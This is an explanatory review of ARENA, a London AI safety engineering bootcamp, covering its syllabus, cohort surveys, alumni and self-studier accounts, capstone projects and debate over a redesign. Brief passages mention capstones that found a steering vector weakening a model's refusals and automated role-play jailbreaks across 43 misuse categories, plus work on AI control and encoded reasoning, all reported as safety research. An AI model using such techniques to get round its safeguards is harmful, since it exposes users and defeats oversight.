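# What participants say about ARENA, the AI alignment engineering bootcamp

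## What is ARENA, and what have its participants written about it?

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a free, full-time bootcamp in London that teaches machine learning engineering to people who want to work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. The course lasts four or five weeks and takes about 30 people at a time. Participants spend most of it writing code, and in the last week they do a short research project called the capstone. ARENA also puts its exercises online for free, so opinions about it come from both alumni, who attended a cohort in person, and self-studiers, who have only used the materials.

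ARENA's syllabus grew out of the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which was run by Redwood Research, an AI safety lab in California, and a deep learning curriculum that the researcher Jacob Hilton wrote for people entering the field. Callum McDougall, who now works at Google DeepMind, founded ARENA, and its first cohort had five full-time participants. The second ran for six weeks in May and June 2023 and included a chapter on training at scale, which means spreading the training of a large model over many processors.

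For the third cohort, in January 2024, ARENA cut the course to four weeks, made the first week optional and planned for 10 to 15 people in person. It also dropped the chapter on training at scale. It later added a week on evals, which are tests of what a language model can do or tends to do, bringing the full course to five weeks. People who attended in 2023 therefore took a noticeably different course from those who attended this year.

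The eighth cohort, ARENA 8.0, ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026. ARENA scheduled the ninth for 5 October to 6 November 2026, with much the same structure. A call for applicants to ARENA 10.0 was online by 30 November, when Zhang (2026) linked to it in *My Experience Self-Studying The ARENA Program*.

### The five weeks

In its impact report on the eighth cohort, the organisers' published account based mainly on surveys, ARENA sets out the weeks in this order:

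- Week 0, neural network fundamentals. Participants build an image classifier and write their own version of backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each of a network's internal numbers should change during training. Two of the 27 skipped this optional week.
- Week 1, transformers and mechanistic interpretability. They build GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch. Then they practise mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally, for instance by finding the parts of a model that track who gave what to whom in a sentence.
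- Week 2, reinforcement learning. They build agents that learn simple tasks by trial and reward, using two standard algorithms (DQN and PPO), and then apply the second to a language model, which is one step in how companies turn a raw model into an assistant.
- Week 3, evals. They write a multiple-choice test for language models, run it with software from the UK's AI Security Institute, and build an agent, a language model that can use tools and act over many steps.
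- Week 4, capstone. They choose a research question or a paper to replicate and spend the week on it, with guidance from the staff and some career talks in between.

The material changes quickly, so older accounts can be out of date. For 2026, ARENA added a chapter on alignment science by McDougall, newer interpretability methods, and exercises on AI control, which aims to get safe work out of a model that may be trying to misbehave. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own* (Lang, 2025) had listed AI control among the topics missing from the syllabus.

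### A normal day

The course is taught through notebooks, which are sets of coding exercises with explanations, automatic tests and solutions. Each is usually meant for one day. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by TheManxLoiner, a LessWrong user who has been both a participant and a teaching assistant (TA) at ARENA, describes a day with a lecture at ten, lunch at noon, a break at half past three and a finish at six. That leaves about six hours of work. Lang puts the time spent programming at six to seven hours.

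People work in pairs and take turns. Lang thinks this makes such long days bearable, because each person can rest their attention, and when one partner is stuck the other often knows how to go on. If neither does, they message a TA on Slack. At the end of the day everyone fills in a two-minute form, and ARENA feeds the answers about partners into an algorithm meant to match people who work well together. At least two outside speakers visit most weeks.

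Few participants finish all the material. Lang counted nine days of content in the 2025 interpretability week alone, so participants had to choose what to work on. TheManxLoiner got through two of the five large interpretability notebooks as a participant, and later helped others with the rest after skimming the start of each. So two alumni of the same cohort may have done quite different exercises, and their opinions of "the interpretability material" are usually based on only part of it.

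ARENA takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office in Shoreditch. The office also houses Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and several other safety organisations, training programmes and independent researchers. Participants eat lunch and dinner alongside them.

### Who gets in, and what it costs them

ARENA asks applicants for good Python, some linear algebra, calculus and probability, a real concern for AI safety and an idea of how the course would help them contribute to it. It doesn't require a degree. Applicants fill in a form, which should take no more than 90 minutes, then take a coding test and have an interview. For the eighth cohort, applications opened on 24 February and decisions came about seven weeks later, on 15 April. Successful applicants then get about eight hours of preparatory reading and exercises.

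The organisers want people who are likely to go into safety work rather than general AI development, because the skills are useful for both. They also say that ARENA is not an entry-level programme. The figures below, from ARENA's reports on its fifth to eighth cohorts, support this.

| Cohort | Applications | Participants | Holding or pursuing a doctorate | Over a year as a software engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
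| 5.0 | about 330 | 28 | 11 | 5 |
| 6.0 | about 280 | 27 | 7 | 6 |
| 7.0 | about 370 | 29 | 7 | 7 |
| 8.0 | 571 | 26 | 12 | 4 |

The last row counts the 26 people who finished ARENA 8.0, after 27 started and one left partway through. About one in 21 applicants started, compared with roughly one participant for every 13 applicants in the previous cohort. ARENA gives both 30 and 35 as the number of people it accepted, but 35 fits better because eight of the 35 could not come, which leaves 27. Eight of the 26 were already in AI safety work or fellowships when they arrived. ARENA describes its earlier cohorts as weighted towards mid-career software engineers, which seems inconsistent with the last column.

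Participants pay no fee and get no stipend. ARENA covers travel to and from London, visa expenses, housing and meals. It covered less for the third cohort, offering £500 towards travel, £1,000 towards housing and up to £500 for a visa. Participants can still lose up to five weeks' income, which is harder on someone with a job and a family than on a doctoral student. MATS, a mentored research fellowship that many ARENA alumni apply to, pays a stipend. For its ten-week autumn programme in 2026, it offered fellows $5,000 a month on top of housing, meals and travel.

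Discussions of ARENA often mention a shorter course, the Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford (ARBOx), which covers part of the ARENA syllabus in two weeks. OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford*, the organisers' page for the 2025 course, lists a small GPT-2, interpretability techniques and the replication of key papers. In the edition where TheManxLoiner was a TA, participants spent five days on neural networks and interpretability, two on reinforcement learning and three on a project.

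### Alumni

The four cohorts in the table total 110 people, but only about half a dozen pieces by in-person alumni of any cohort are easy to find on personal websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (the last two are where people in AI safety mostly write). None is meant as a review of the whole experience.

Lang's guide comes closest to an account of self-study. Its title suggests that he studied alone, but he attended in person and says he never tried the course by himself. He wrote the guide because people kept asking him for advice. It goes through the notebooks day by day and says which to do and which to skip. The guide is first-hand evidence about the quality of particular exercises, but an informed guess about what it is like to study alone. Lang also warns that he already knew much of the theory, so others might get more from the readings than he did.

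In a post, TheManxLoiner argues for rebuilding the course around short research projects. TheManxLoiner has been involved in an unusual number of AI safety programmes and was a research manager at MATS when writing the post. That experience is useful for comparing what ARENA teaches with what researchers do all day, but it may also bias the comparison towards research, which is what MATS offers. TheManxLoiner dictated the text and had Google's Gemini turn it into a post, with light editing, so the exact wording doesn't deserve much weight.

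The longest personal testimony by an alumnus is sturb's comment below that proposal. Sturb, who has also completed MATS, distinguishes the benefits of the exercises from those of the people and the place. Because the comment was written to support changing the course, it focuses on what could be different. James Hindmarch, who led the eighth cohort, responds to the proposal in the same thread, one of the few places where alumni and organisers argue in public.

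The remaining accounts are minor. A member of the 2023 cohort posted a short, warm note on a personal site. They had missed the reinforcement learning and training-at-scale chapters because of commitments to MATS. Another person from that cohort commented on job prospects. A commenter on the call for applicants to the third cohort reported that the second had taken 40 or more hours a week.

Accounts like these can establish that a notebook was too long for a day or that an explanation confused a capable person, but not how common such experiences were, because the writers selected themselves. All the longer pieces come from people who stayed close to the field and had something they wanted to say. Someone who found the course mediocre and went back to an old job has little reason to write about it on LessWrong. Alumni may also be polite because the field is small, and a critic of ARENA may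 later apply to work with its staff or their friends. TheManxLoiner's critique begins by calling ARENA "obviously valuable". Still, two of the sharpest comments on the course come from alumni who did well afterwards, so the bias is not only towards praise.

### Capstone write-ups

Some participants publish their capstones. These posts are direct evidence of what a few people produced at the end of the course, but they contain little about the weeks before. They are probably also better than the typical capstone, since participants seldom write up unsuccessful projects. In its report on the fourth cohort, ARENA narrowed the selection further by linking to two capstones that had particularly impressed the organisers. Some teams keep working after the final week, so a published capstone may contain much more than a week's work.

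### Self-studiers

About as many accounts come from people who used the materials without attending as from alumni. Zhang's, from 30 November 2026, is the most recent of these and one of the few by someone who completed the whole programme. Zhang is a software engineer in the Seattle area who studied some machine learning during a master's degree, before GPT-2 came out in 2019. Zhang followed Lang's guide throughout and wrote the post to update it, so the post is also a partial test of Lang's advice.

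*Deco's Quick takes*, a series of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how Deco, a software engineer who was changing careers, spent two weeks at ARBOx in Oxford and then about four weeks studying ARENA's fundamentals alone. The praise for classmates and patient partners is about ARBOx, and the account of ARENA covers only its materials. The text is Deco's draft as edited by Anthropic's Claude, and Deco posted it to ask readers whether they liked the style.

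Other self-studiers did much less of the course. *ARENA learning experience*, a log from 2023, records 42.7 hours in all, which an in-person participant would reach in about a week and a half. *ARENA*, a page on a personal site, lists the topics that a study group covered, with almost no comment. *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026), on the blog of the Japanese IT company Classmethod, describes a first try of the notebooks and reports that other users had copied the code repository 777 times by August 2026. If even a small part of those copies led to serious study, the people who wrote about it are a tiny minority, and those who gave up early are mostly missing from the written accounts.

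These accounts are most useful for judging the notebooks, because the writers had no TA to clear up a bad explanation. They provide no direct evidence about the lectures, the pair programming or the office.

### Participants in the impact reports

The impact reports offer far more complete coverage than any collection of blog posts. ARENA surveyed all 26 people who finished the eighth cohort, once before the first day and once on the last, with matching questions. The organisers also sorted the free-text answers by theme and counted how many people raised each one. However, the closing survey leaves out the person who dropped out, and everyone else answered it on the final day of an intense month, before they could know how much the course would help.

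The ratings cover every participant, but ARENA selected the quotations. It did so for a report meant to judge the programme against its own goals, whose likely readers include future applicants and funders. The section on integration into the AI safety community prints 20 anonymous remarks by participants. All are favourable, and six praise the TAs. The organisers also report complaints about the crowded office, the hot bedrooms and the morning lectures, which around ten of the 26 criticised. However, they paraphrase nearly all of these complaints, whereas they quote the praise directly.

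## What do participants praise and criticise about the course?

Most people who finish ARENA like it a great deal. ARENA reported that on the last day of the eighth cohort, the 26 participants gave it an average of 8.8 out of 10 for enjoyment, 8.7 for teaching, 8.1 for the exercises and 9.4 for the value of working at LISA. High marks are to be expected on the last day, so the differences between cohorts and the reasons people gave are more informative.

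| Average rating out of 10 | ARENA 5.0 | ARENA 6.0 | ARENA 7.0 | ARENA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall enjoyment | 9.3 | 8.9 | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| Achieved own goals | 8.8 | 8.5 | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| Value of being at LISA | 9.6 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

The eighth cohort gave the lowest marks of the four, though on enjoyment it was about level with the sixth. In the seventh cohort, 21 of 29 people gave enjoyment a perfect score, compared with 10 of 26 in the eighth. Housing may explain part of the drop. ARENA put the seventh cohort in a single building near the office, and participants praised it as a place to get to know each other. The eighth cohort had a 40-minute commute and no air conditioning during a series of heatwaves. But housing doesn't obviously explain why the rating for the exercises also fell, from 8.7 to 8.1, just after ARENA had made its largest ever addition to the materials. With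 fewer than 30 people in a cohort, some of the change could also be due to chance.

ARENA also asked participants to name the most valuable thing they had gained, and counted the themes in their answers. In the eighth cohort, 18 of the 39 mentions were of machine learning skills, 12 of personal connections, five of confidence to do technical safety work and four of career prospects. ARENA counted each person at most once per theme, so 69% of the participants named skills and 46% named connections. In the fifth cohort, 57% of those who answered named skills, and in the seventh, 48% did. ARENA's printed percentages look different because it divided by people in the earlier report and by mentions in the later ones. Skills came first in all three cohorts, but in the seventh they had only 14 mentions, compared with 12 each for connections and confidence.

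### Teaching, pairs and the office

Participants praise the TAs most warmly. Those in the eighth cohort described them as patient, knowledgeable and willing to admit what they didn't understand. "The TAs honestly made the programme," one wrote. Another was grateful that they would go over the mathematics repeatedly. Participants in the fifth and seventh cohorts made similar comments, often about David Quarel, the head TA. Ratings for teaching are also high, though they fell slightly, from 9.3 in the fifth cohort to 8.9 in the seventh and 8.7 in the eighth.

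Opinions of the morning lectures are more mixed. About ten participants in the eighth cohort criticised them. Most of these found them rushed, especially in reinforcement learning, and a few thought the slides were too crowded for the office's television screen. About as many praised the lectures, and one person called them the most useful part of the day. The lectures were already fast in the fifth cohort, when a participant marvelled at how quickly Quarel had taught all the reinforcement learning, a remark ARENA printed as praise. Some participants wanted longer lectures and less pair programming. Others suggested reading the material first and meeting later for questions, or getting a short outline the evening before, which would take ARENA little effort to try.

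Participants in the eighth cohort disagreed more about pair programming than about anything else. Many thought it the most valuable format for this material, and said they had picked up skills from their partners that were not in the syllabus. ARENA doesn't explain what the others disliked, but unequal skill is a likely reason, since participants arrive with very different backgrounds. The software engineer who went from ARBOx to studying ARENA's fundamentals alone had often been the weaker partner in Oxford, and found it very useful to have someone explain things on the spot. The stronger partners may have got less out of it. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own* mentions another drawback, which is that pairing works only if everyone studies the same material at the same pace.

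For some participants, the main benefit was that they did the work at all. One person in the eighth cohort thought they could have learned the material almost as quickly on their own, but that ARENA had supplied "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Someone in the fifth cohort could compare the course with studying alone, because they had started the material at home and felt their momentum fading after the first week.

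Participants also learn a lot from the people around them. Many in the eighth cohort said they learned most about the wider field over lunch and dinner at LISA, and several valued the evening talks for explaining how different organisations do research and hire. But the office has become crowded, and four of the 26 said this hurt their concentration. In the seventh cohort, nobody rated LISA below nine.

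### The notebooks

The exercises on building a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, get the most consistent praise. One participant in the eighth cohort said the day spent building GPT-2 felt "like I learned months of work in just a few hours". Lang, who thinks people can skip several other days, calls the transformer notebook very important and recommends doing almost all of it. A member of the 2023 cohort wrote that the materials had improved their conceptual understanding as well as their engineering.

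The interpretability week is popular, but some participants find it too full. Nine people in the eighth cohort named it as their favourite part of the course, more than any other week, and so did 15 of the 29 in the seventh. Yet several found its pace too intense, and some said that they and others had got through only about half of it. There were similar complaints in the sixth cohort, where eight of 27 people thought the whole course was too short. ARENA said one main reason was that they wanted two weeks for interpretability. Between the sixth and eighth cohorts, ARENA added more interpretability exercises without adding any days. Six of 26 people in the eighth cohort also wanted a longer course, mostly for time to go back over what they had learned.

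Leaving a notebook unfinished may matter less than it seems at the time. An alumnus who has also been a TA argues that people can get most of a notebook's value without finishing it, and Lang had the impression that the later parts of most days were less important. The exercises already have importance ratings, which Lang found useful. ARENA could probably remove much of the frustration by telling pairs where they can stop.

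The evals week has a clearer quality problem. Participants in the eighth cohort often found its exercises less polished than the earlier ones and got less immediate feedback on whether they were on the right track. Some wanted more guidance on what makes an eval strong, including how to use baselines and judge statistical significance. Only one of the 26 chose it as their favourite week. A year earlier, after the fifth cohort, ARENA had listed the evals section among the things to improve and singled out two of its days. One was the day on agents, which Lang found "fuzzy" because there are so many ways to build an agent.

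Some of these problems come from the subject itself, because it is harder for a computer to check whether a test question measures what its author intended than whether backpropagation code returns the right numbers. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* even counts the clear right answers in most ARENA exercises as a weakness, because research seldom has them. But ARENA could still add the missing guidance on baselines and statistics. Several of the critics wanted to keep the week, and participants liked the new exercises on AI control.

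### Topics that people miss

In 2025, Lang complained that a course with "alignment" in its name had almost nothing on how to align an AI system. The exception was one stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone replying to his guide defended the gap, saying that people can learn about alignment in a reading course and come to ARENA for the skills.

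ARENA has since moved some way towards Lang's position. Besides AI control, it added a chapter on alignment science with five sets of exercises. One covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. The participants who mentioned these exercises liked them, although some sets take longer than a day. Judging by the titles, most of the chapter is about studying misbehaviour in models, and less is about training them to behave well. Lang had also found nothing on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on work that people can't easily check. In 2026 it was still among participants' most requested topics.

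They also asked for practice in agentic coding, which means directing AI agents that write and run code. This seems sensible, since *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* describes coding with language models as a normal part of safety research. A commenter on Lang's guide thinks learners should already leave chores such as logging and plotting to a language model and spend their time on the code that matters. Other frequent requests were for more on AI control and for red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. One participant questioned whether interpretability should still take up so much of the course, given what the industry now works on. Cutting it back would make room for these topics but shorten the week that people like best.

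ARENA has been quicker to fix practical problems. Participants in the fourth cohort complained about their accommodation, the paperwork, getting only a month's notice and the abrupt end of the course. For the fifth cohort, ARENA visited every property before booking it, automated reimbursements, gave six weeks' notice and added career sessions to the final week. Housing became a problem again during hot weather in 2026, but the other three complaints don't reappear in ARENA's report on the eighth cohort.

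ARENA has been slower to improve the exercises partly by choice. After the fifth cohort, it decided that supporting people who use its materials elsewhere would do more good than "chasing marginal gains in the in-person programme". It planned lecture recordings, walkthroughs of key exercises and a learning website, and the website was ready by the time it reported on the seventh cohort. This is a reasonable priority for an organisation that turns away most of its applicants, but as a result, participants in London have worked through evals exercises with known faults.

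### Confidence before and after

ARENA's opening and closing surveys also ask people to rate their own skills. These are some of the averages for the eighth cohort:

| Skill, self-rated out of 10 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, the software library used in the exercises | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| Building a small transformer | 6.6 | 9.2 |
| Interpretability in general | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Finding circuits, the parts of a model that do a particular job | 4.3 | 7.9 |
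| Reinforcement learning in general | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Building a PPO agent | 2.9 | 7.6 |
| Evals in general | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Designing an eval | 5.0 | 8.1 |

The rating for PPO, one of the two reinforcement learning algorithms in the course, rose more than any other in the survey. Participants had worked on a PPO agent about two weeks earlier, with a partner, automatic tests and a TA nearby. A rating of 7.6 probably means that they remember doing it and expect that they could do it again. It is unknown whether they could, because ARENA gives applicants a coding test but reports no test at the end, and it has no comparison group. Participants can also feel more confident than their understanding justifies. Lang wasn't sure the PPO notebook was fully correct, and thought it explained one important calculation badly.

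People's standards also change as they learn. Some participants in the sixth cohort said that the course had shown them how much they hadn't known, so their first ratings had been too high and the survey understated their progress. In the eighth cohort, the survey may have overstated progress. Most people thought their first ratings had been about right, but a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves, which makes their measured gains too large. Only two said they had overestimated themselves.

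A cohort that starts lower also has more room to improve. The seventh cohort rated itself 5.5 on building a PPO agent at the start and 9.0 at the end, so it gained less than the eighth but finished higher. The gains therefore don't show that ARENA taught the eighth cohort better. The scores do support the more modest conclusion that people leave feeling able to build several things that most of them were unsure about five weeks earlier.

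### How long would it take alone?

ARENA asks participants how many weeks they would have needed to learn each unit alone to the same standard.

| Unit | Weeks at ARENA | Weeks alone, ARENA 8.0 estimate | Implied speed-up | Range of estimates, ARENA 5.0 to 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 times | 1.6 to 2.6 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 times | 2.4 to 3.5 |
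| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 times | 2.7 to 3.3 |
| Evals | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 times | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| All four | 4 | 9.6 | 2.4 times | 9.3 to 10.8 |

The estimate of 9.6 weeks excludes the capstone, so it should be compared with the other four weeks of the course. By this estimate, attending saves about five and a half weeks, including more than two weeks on reinforcement learning but only a day or two on evals.

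The differences between the units are more believable than the total. Participants especially praised the teaching of reinforcement learning, and Lang thought that unit's written explanations were weak in places, so someone studying alone would plausibly lose the most in that unit. Evals came last or joint last in all four cohorts, and several people who took that week thought they could have learned much of it alone.

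The total is a guess, mostly by people who had never tried the alternative. A "week" could mean 30 hours to one respondent and ten to another. Someone who finished half of the interpretability exercises may have estimated the time for only that half. The average for interpretability fell from 3.2 weeks in the seventh cohort to 2.4 in the eighth, even though there was more material, and ARENA gives no reason. Better AI tutors might explain the drop, since Zhang began studying interpretability with one in 2026, but the two cohorts were also different groups of people, which could be the whole explanation.

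The question also only makes sense if people studying alone would finish. One participant in the eighth cohort doubted they would have learned even 10% of the material on their own, and one in the seventh didn't think they would have succeeded remotely. For people like them, an estimate in weeks doesn't capture the main benefit of attending.

Records of solo study are rare, and the two available for the fundamentals differ widely. The estimate of 2.6 weeks comes to 78 hours at about six hours a day. *ARENA learning experience* (2023) reports 8.7 hours of self-study on an earlier version of the unit, with some of it skipped. The software engineer who came from ARBOx had spent about four weeks on the fundamentals and was still working on them when the post was published. The time depends heavily on what a person wants from the material, since the self-studier was sampling the course and the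 engineer was trying to master it.

### What studying alone is like

Zhang worked through the whole programme alone and rated it 9 out of 10 for usefulness and enjoyment, about what alumni give the course in London. The notebooks evidently work well for at least some people without lectures or TAs. Zhang complained that the order of the sections is sometimes confusing and that studying alone can get isolating. The confusion may arise because ARENA leaves independent learners to work out their own route. Its resources page for them says that it doesn't want to impose a particular way of studying and doesn't expect them to keep up with the in-person cohort.

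Other accounts support the complaint about isolation. The engineer from ARBOx found it inspiring to be among 19 others in Oxford, and wrote that working on AI safety alone can feel overwhelming. Lang expects people without a partner or a TA to get stuck more often and for longer.

One advantage of studying alone is setting your own pace. In Oxford, the engineer had struggled most with gaps in their knowledge of PyTorch, linear algebra and operations on tensors, the arrays of numbers that neural networks work with. Afterwards they slowed down and used flashcards, videos and the additional readings, which people at ARENA often skim to finish a notebook in a day. The six people in the eighth cohort who wanted a longer course said they lacked a similar opportunity. For a beginner, some of the extra weeks of studying alone may be well spent, although ARENA treats them purely as a drawback in its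 question about self-study.

Self-studiers can also skip material, and Lang doesn't think most of them should do all of it. He would skip the day on ray tracing, which teaches array operations through computer graphics, and the section on training across several processors, which he found badly explained. The 2023 self-studier also skipped ray tracing, because it seemed too advanced to be necessary. A commenter replying to Lang agreed and added that at one day of content a week, the four taught weeks would take about half a year (strictly, 20 weeks), which is a long time to put off starting a project. Another commenter skipped the fundamentals after covering similar content at university, and hoped to finish most of the rest in a few months of part-time study.

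Lang suggests that anyone unsure whether they could manage alone test themselves by doing enough of the prerequisites to move on, then the day on image-recognition networks, then the day on transformers, and timing each part.

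## Does the course prepare people to do research?

ARENA's participants spend four weeks mostly on problems that someone else has chosen and solved, then choose their own for the capstone in the fifth. ARENA describes the capstone as a one-week research project, with mentoring, that builds on the earlier material. One suggestion is to reuse the method participants have used to trace how GPT-2 keeps track of who gave what to whom, this time to study something else the model does. ARENA wants the week to give people "a taste of what real AI safety research looks like". Since the fifth cohort, the week has also included careers talks and advice, so participants don't spend all of it on research.

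### Two capstones from the fourth cohort

In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg studied a small language model that predicts the next character in written records of chess games. Other researchers had already analysed it with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that split a model's internal activity into thousands of features, in the hope that each one stands for something a person can recognise. These researchers had found 30 features that seemed to show perfectly whether the player to move was in check. Kutasov and Steinberg asked whether people could interpret these features in more detail, and whether the model used them to choose its next move.

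Kutasov and Steinberg ran 100 games through the model and noted when each feature was strongly active. Almost half of all the features were each active on only one part of the notation, such as the full stop after a move number. They concluded that many of the 30 probably had no effect on the predictions the earlier researchers had looked at. Some of the others had a narrower meaning than "check". One responded to attacks by a knight, and another to a rook or queen attacking from the side. When they artificially increased the activation of all 30, the model became much more likely to move its king.

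Their most surprising result came from their last experiment, in which they deleted the plus sign that marks a check in chess notation. The sign is redundant because the position already shows the check. Without it, the 30 features almost never became active, and the chance that the model would pick a legal move fell from about 100% to 60%. That is still higher than they would expect from a model with no information about the check, and the model could also predict the missing plus sign about 97% of the time. Both results suggest that it stores some information about check elsewhere, but they couldn't say where. Prince, a blogger who later discussed the project, simplified these findings by writing that the model relied on the plus sign instead of working out whether the king was under attack.

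Kutasov and Steinberg call their work "5 days of hacking", warn that there may be bugs, and admit that some of their cut-offs were arbitrary. They had help from the TAs and from Adam Karvonen, who co-wrote the paper they were building on. Still, they showed good judgement about experiments. When a reader suggested having an AI model label the features, they replied that this could mislead because check is rare. If you compare the moments when a feature is active with random other moments, "the king is in check" will look like an excellent explanation even for a feature that misses most checks.

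*ARENA4.0 Capstone* is by two participants who describe themselves as "noobs in this field". They had four days and chose to replicate an existing method, MELBO, to keep the project small. MELBO looks for steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that change a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. Researchers don't have to choose a behaviour in advance. MELBO searches for vectors that, when added at an early layer, change a later layer's activity as much as possible, and researchers then see what each one does. The pair wanted to know whether this would work on a much smaller model, a version of Meta's Llama with one billion parameters.

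The replication at least partly worked. The pair found recognisable effects from several of 128 vectors. One made the model more willing to answer requests it would normally refuse, and subtracting that vector made the model refuse to write a haiku about flowers. The pair noted that adding the vector often just made the model list far-fetched innocent meanings of a request. Other vectors made the model reply in German or Vietnamese, or talk like a crisis helpline. The pair didn't try to replicate everything in the original article, and they never found its vector for the video game Minecraft.

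The vectors' strength took longer to get right. Weak vectors did nothing interesting and strong ones produced nonsense, so the pair tested a range and scored the answers for comprehensibility and diversity. They expected diversity to keep rising as the answers turned to noise, but the score collapsed. They blamed the metric and the way they had sampled the answers, but they may simply have misread the score. According to a note under one graph, the "diversity score" is the average similarity between answers. If that is right, a low score means that the answers vary a lot, as the pair had predicted. The automatic tests in a notebook catch code that returns the wrong number, but they don't catch someone misreading a correct one. An experienced mentor might have noticed the mistake quickly.

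### How typical are they?

Not every team does as well as the two that ARENA singled out, and some choose questions that can't be answered in a week. In *ARENA 6.0 Capstone*, Baroni and Baker (2025) write that their project on encoded reasoning fell short of its aim, partly because they had only five days and little experience with reinforcement learning.

In *ARENA 2.0*, their report on the 2023 cohort, the organisers O'Rourke and McDougall say that the capstone projects far exceeded their expectations and that several participants kept working on theirs long after the course. One team automated a way of getting language models to drop their safeguards by having them play a character, and tested it across 43 kinds of misuse. Another looked for the place where a maze-solving network had learned the wrong goal. Both teams had mentors, which makes it harder to tell how much the participants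 could have done by themselves.

In the closing survey for that cohort, 12 of 15 people agreed that the capstone had given them a clearer idea of independent research and made them feel better prepared for it. The other three were neutral. O'Rourke and McDougall also wanted a standard way to assess each project, covering depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clarity and code quality. Such scores would have been better evidence than a survey, but ARENA's reports on the fourth to eighth cohorts don't contain any.

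One member of the fourth cohort told ARENA, "If I have a project idea, I know where to start". In the fifth, four of the 23 people who named their most valuable gain mentioned being able to carry out a project quickly, according to ARENA. Both of the fourth-cohort write-ups also use techniques close to ones that participants had practised in the interpretability week, so these teams probably learned their techniques from the notebooks. Learning techniques is modest preparation for research, because it doesn't teach people how to choose a question or judge whether to believe the answer.

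### More time for projects

Participants keep asking for a longer capstone. In the sixth cohort, those who told ARENA the course was too short gave lack of time for the capstone as one of their two main reasons. Some in the seventh wanted to extend the capstone into a longer research sprint, and several in the eighth made similar requests.

Yet fewer people now choose the capstone as their favourite part of the course. Eight of 28 did in the fifth cohort, five of 27 in the sixth, four of 29 in the seventh and three of 26 in the eighth. The numbers are small, and ARENA gives no reason for the fall. The taught weeks may have become more appealing. Or people may get into a question during the capstone week but run out of time to make progress on it, which would also explain the requests for more time.

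ARENA also ran a hackathon during the eighth cohort, and participants liked having a second chance to do a self-contained project. It gave them more practice in choosing a question without adding a week to the course. Someone in the sixth cohort had also mentioned enjoying a hackathon, so this may not have been the first.

### Replacing the exercises with research

TheManxLoiner wants to go much further and replace the notebooks with four week-long research projects. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, which was online by January 2026, describes the daily work of AI safety researchers as designing experiments, setting up the computers to run them, writing code with the help of language models and developing a sense of which questions are worth asking. Most notebook exercises are small and self-contained, with a known answer and ready-made tests, so participants get little practice at deciding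 what to do when nobody knows the answer. TheManxLoiner concludes that the field is not short of the skills the notebooks teach.

TheManxLoiner doesn't think ARENA concentrates on machine learning skills. Participants learn to write networks and training loops, but have little time for collecting and cleaning data, choosing hardware or managing a cluster of computers. They also mostly use the training settings in the notebooks. This mattered for the pair who replicated MELBO, because they had to find the right strength themselves and spent a good part of a four-day project on it.

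The new course would look like this:

- Week 0 (optional): research engineering, including coding with language models, estimating how much computing power a project needs and running code safely in isolation. There would also be sessions on project management, AI safety strategy and resolving conflicts.
- Week 1: an interpretability project.
- Week 2: an evals project.
- Week 3: a project on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it.
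- Week 4: a topic of the participant's choice, or work on open-source software alongside the people who maintain it.

Applicants would take a test on the content of the existing notebooks. Fellows from programmes such as MATS would mentor the projects for a week at a time, which would give the fellows low-stakes practice at mentoring. Participants would have to share their work, so that other programmes could judge them by it as well as by the name of the course.

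Many of these projects would fail or turn out superficial. TheManxLoiner accepts this because failure is normal in research and the main aim is to learn. That seems right for a training course, as long as someone helps participants understand what went wrong.

### An alumnus who agrees

The best evidence for the proposal is sturb's comment below it. Sturb enjoyed ARENA and rates its materials highly, but thinks most of the really valuable content would fit into one week, mainly the material on transformers and parts of the interpretability unit. Sturb says that working through set problems has done little to make them a better researcher, that studies of learning in general have found little transfer between domains, and that many excellent interpretability researchers they know never did anything like ARENA's notebooks.

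Sturb thinks the hard parts of research are taste, experimental design and asking questions that will yield a lot of information. Writing code, which is mainly what ARENA teaches, is a smaller part and the one coding agents can most easily take over. Sturb agrees that researchers need some underlying knowledge, but expects them to pick it up by doing research and talking with others. Someone who suddenly needed the skills from one of ARENA's weeks could presumably learn the core of them in about a week.

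This is one person's experience, but sturb has since completed MATS and can compare the exercises with actual research, which participants surveyed on the last day of the course usually can't. The point about coding agents is probably stronger now, because the agents have improved. Participants in the eighth cohort also wanted to learn to work with them.

The comparison with researchers who never did the notebooks is less convincing. They may have learned the same things during a doctorate or on the job, and people who became excellent researchers without a course are not a fair sample of everyone who might take one. People also easily underrate basic knowledge once they have it. Sturb still thinks that for most people in AI safety, attending ARENA is almost certainly much better than not attending, but credits that largely to the people and the chance to work with them, which research projects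 could also provide.

### The replies

Several commenters on *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* objected to the entrance test. One calculated that a disciplined person who did a notebook every two weeks would need most of a year to qualify. Another thought ARENA would lose talented programmers who have no time to finish the material alone. Hindmarch, who runs the course, expected too few applicants because people generally struggle to work through the notebooks by themselves.

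TheManxLoiner replied that most of the value is in a few notebooks, which would make the test easier to pass. But that doesn't help people who need the structure of a course to finish.

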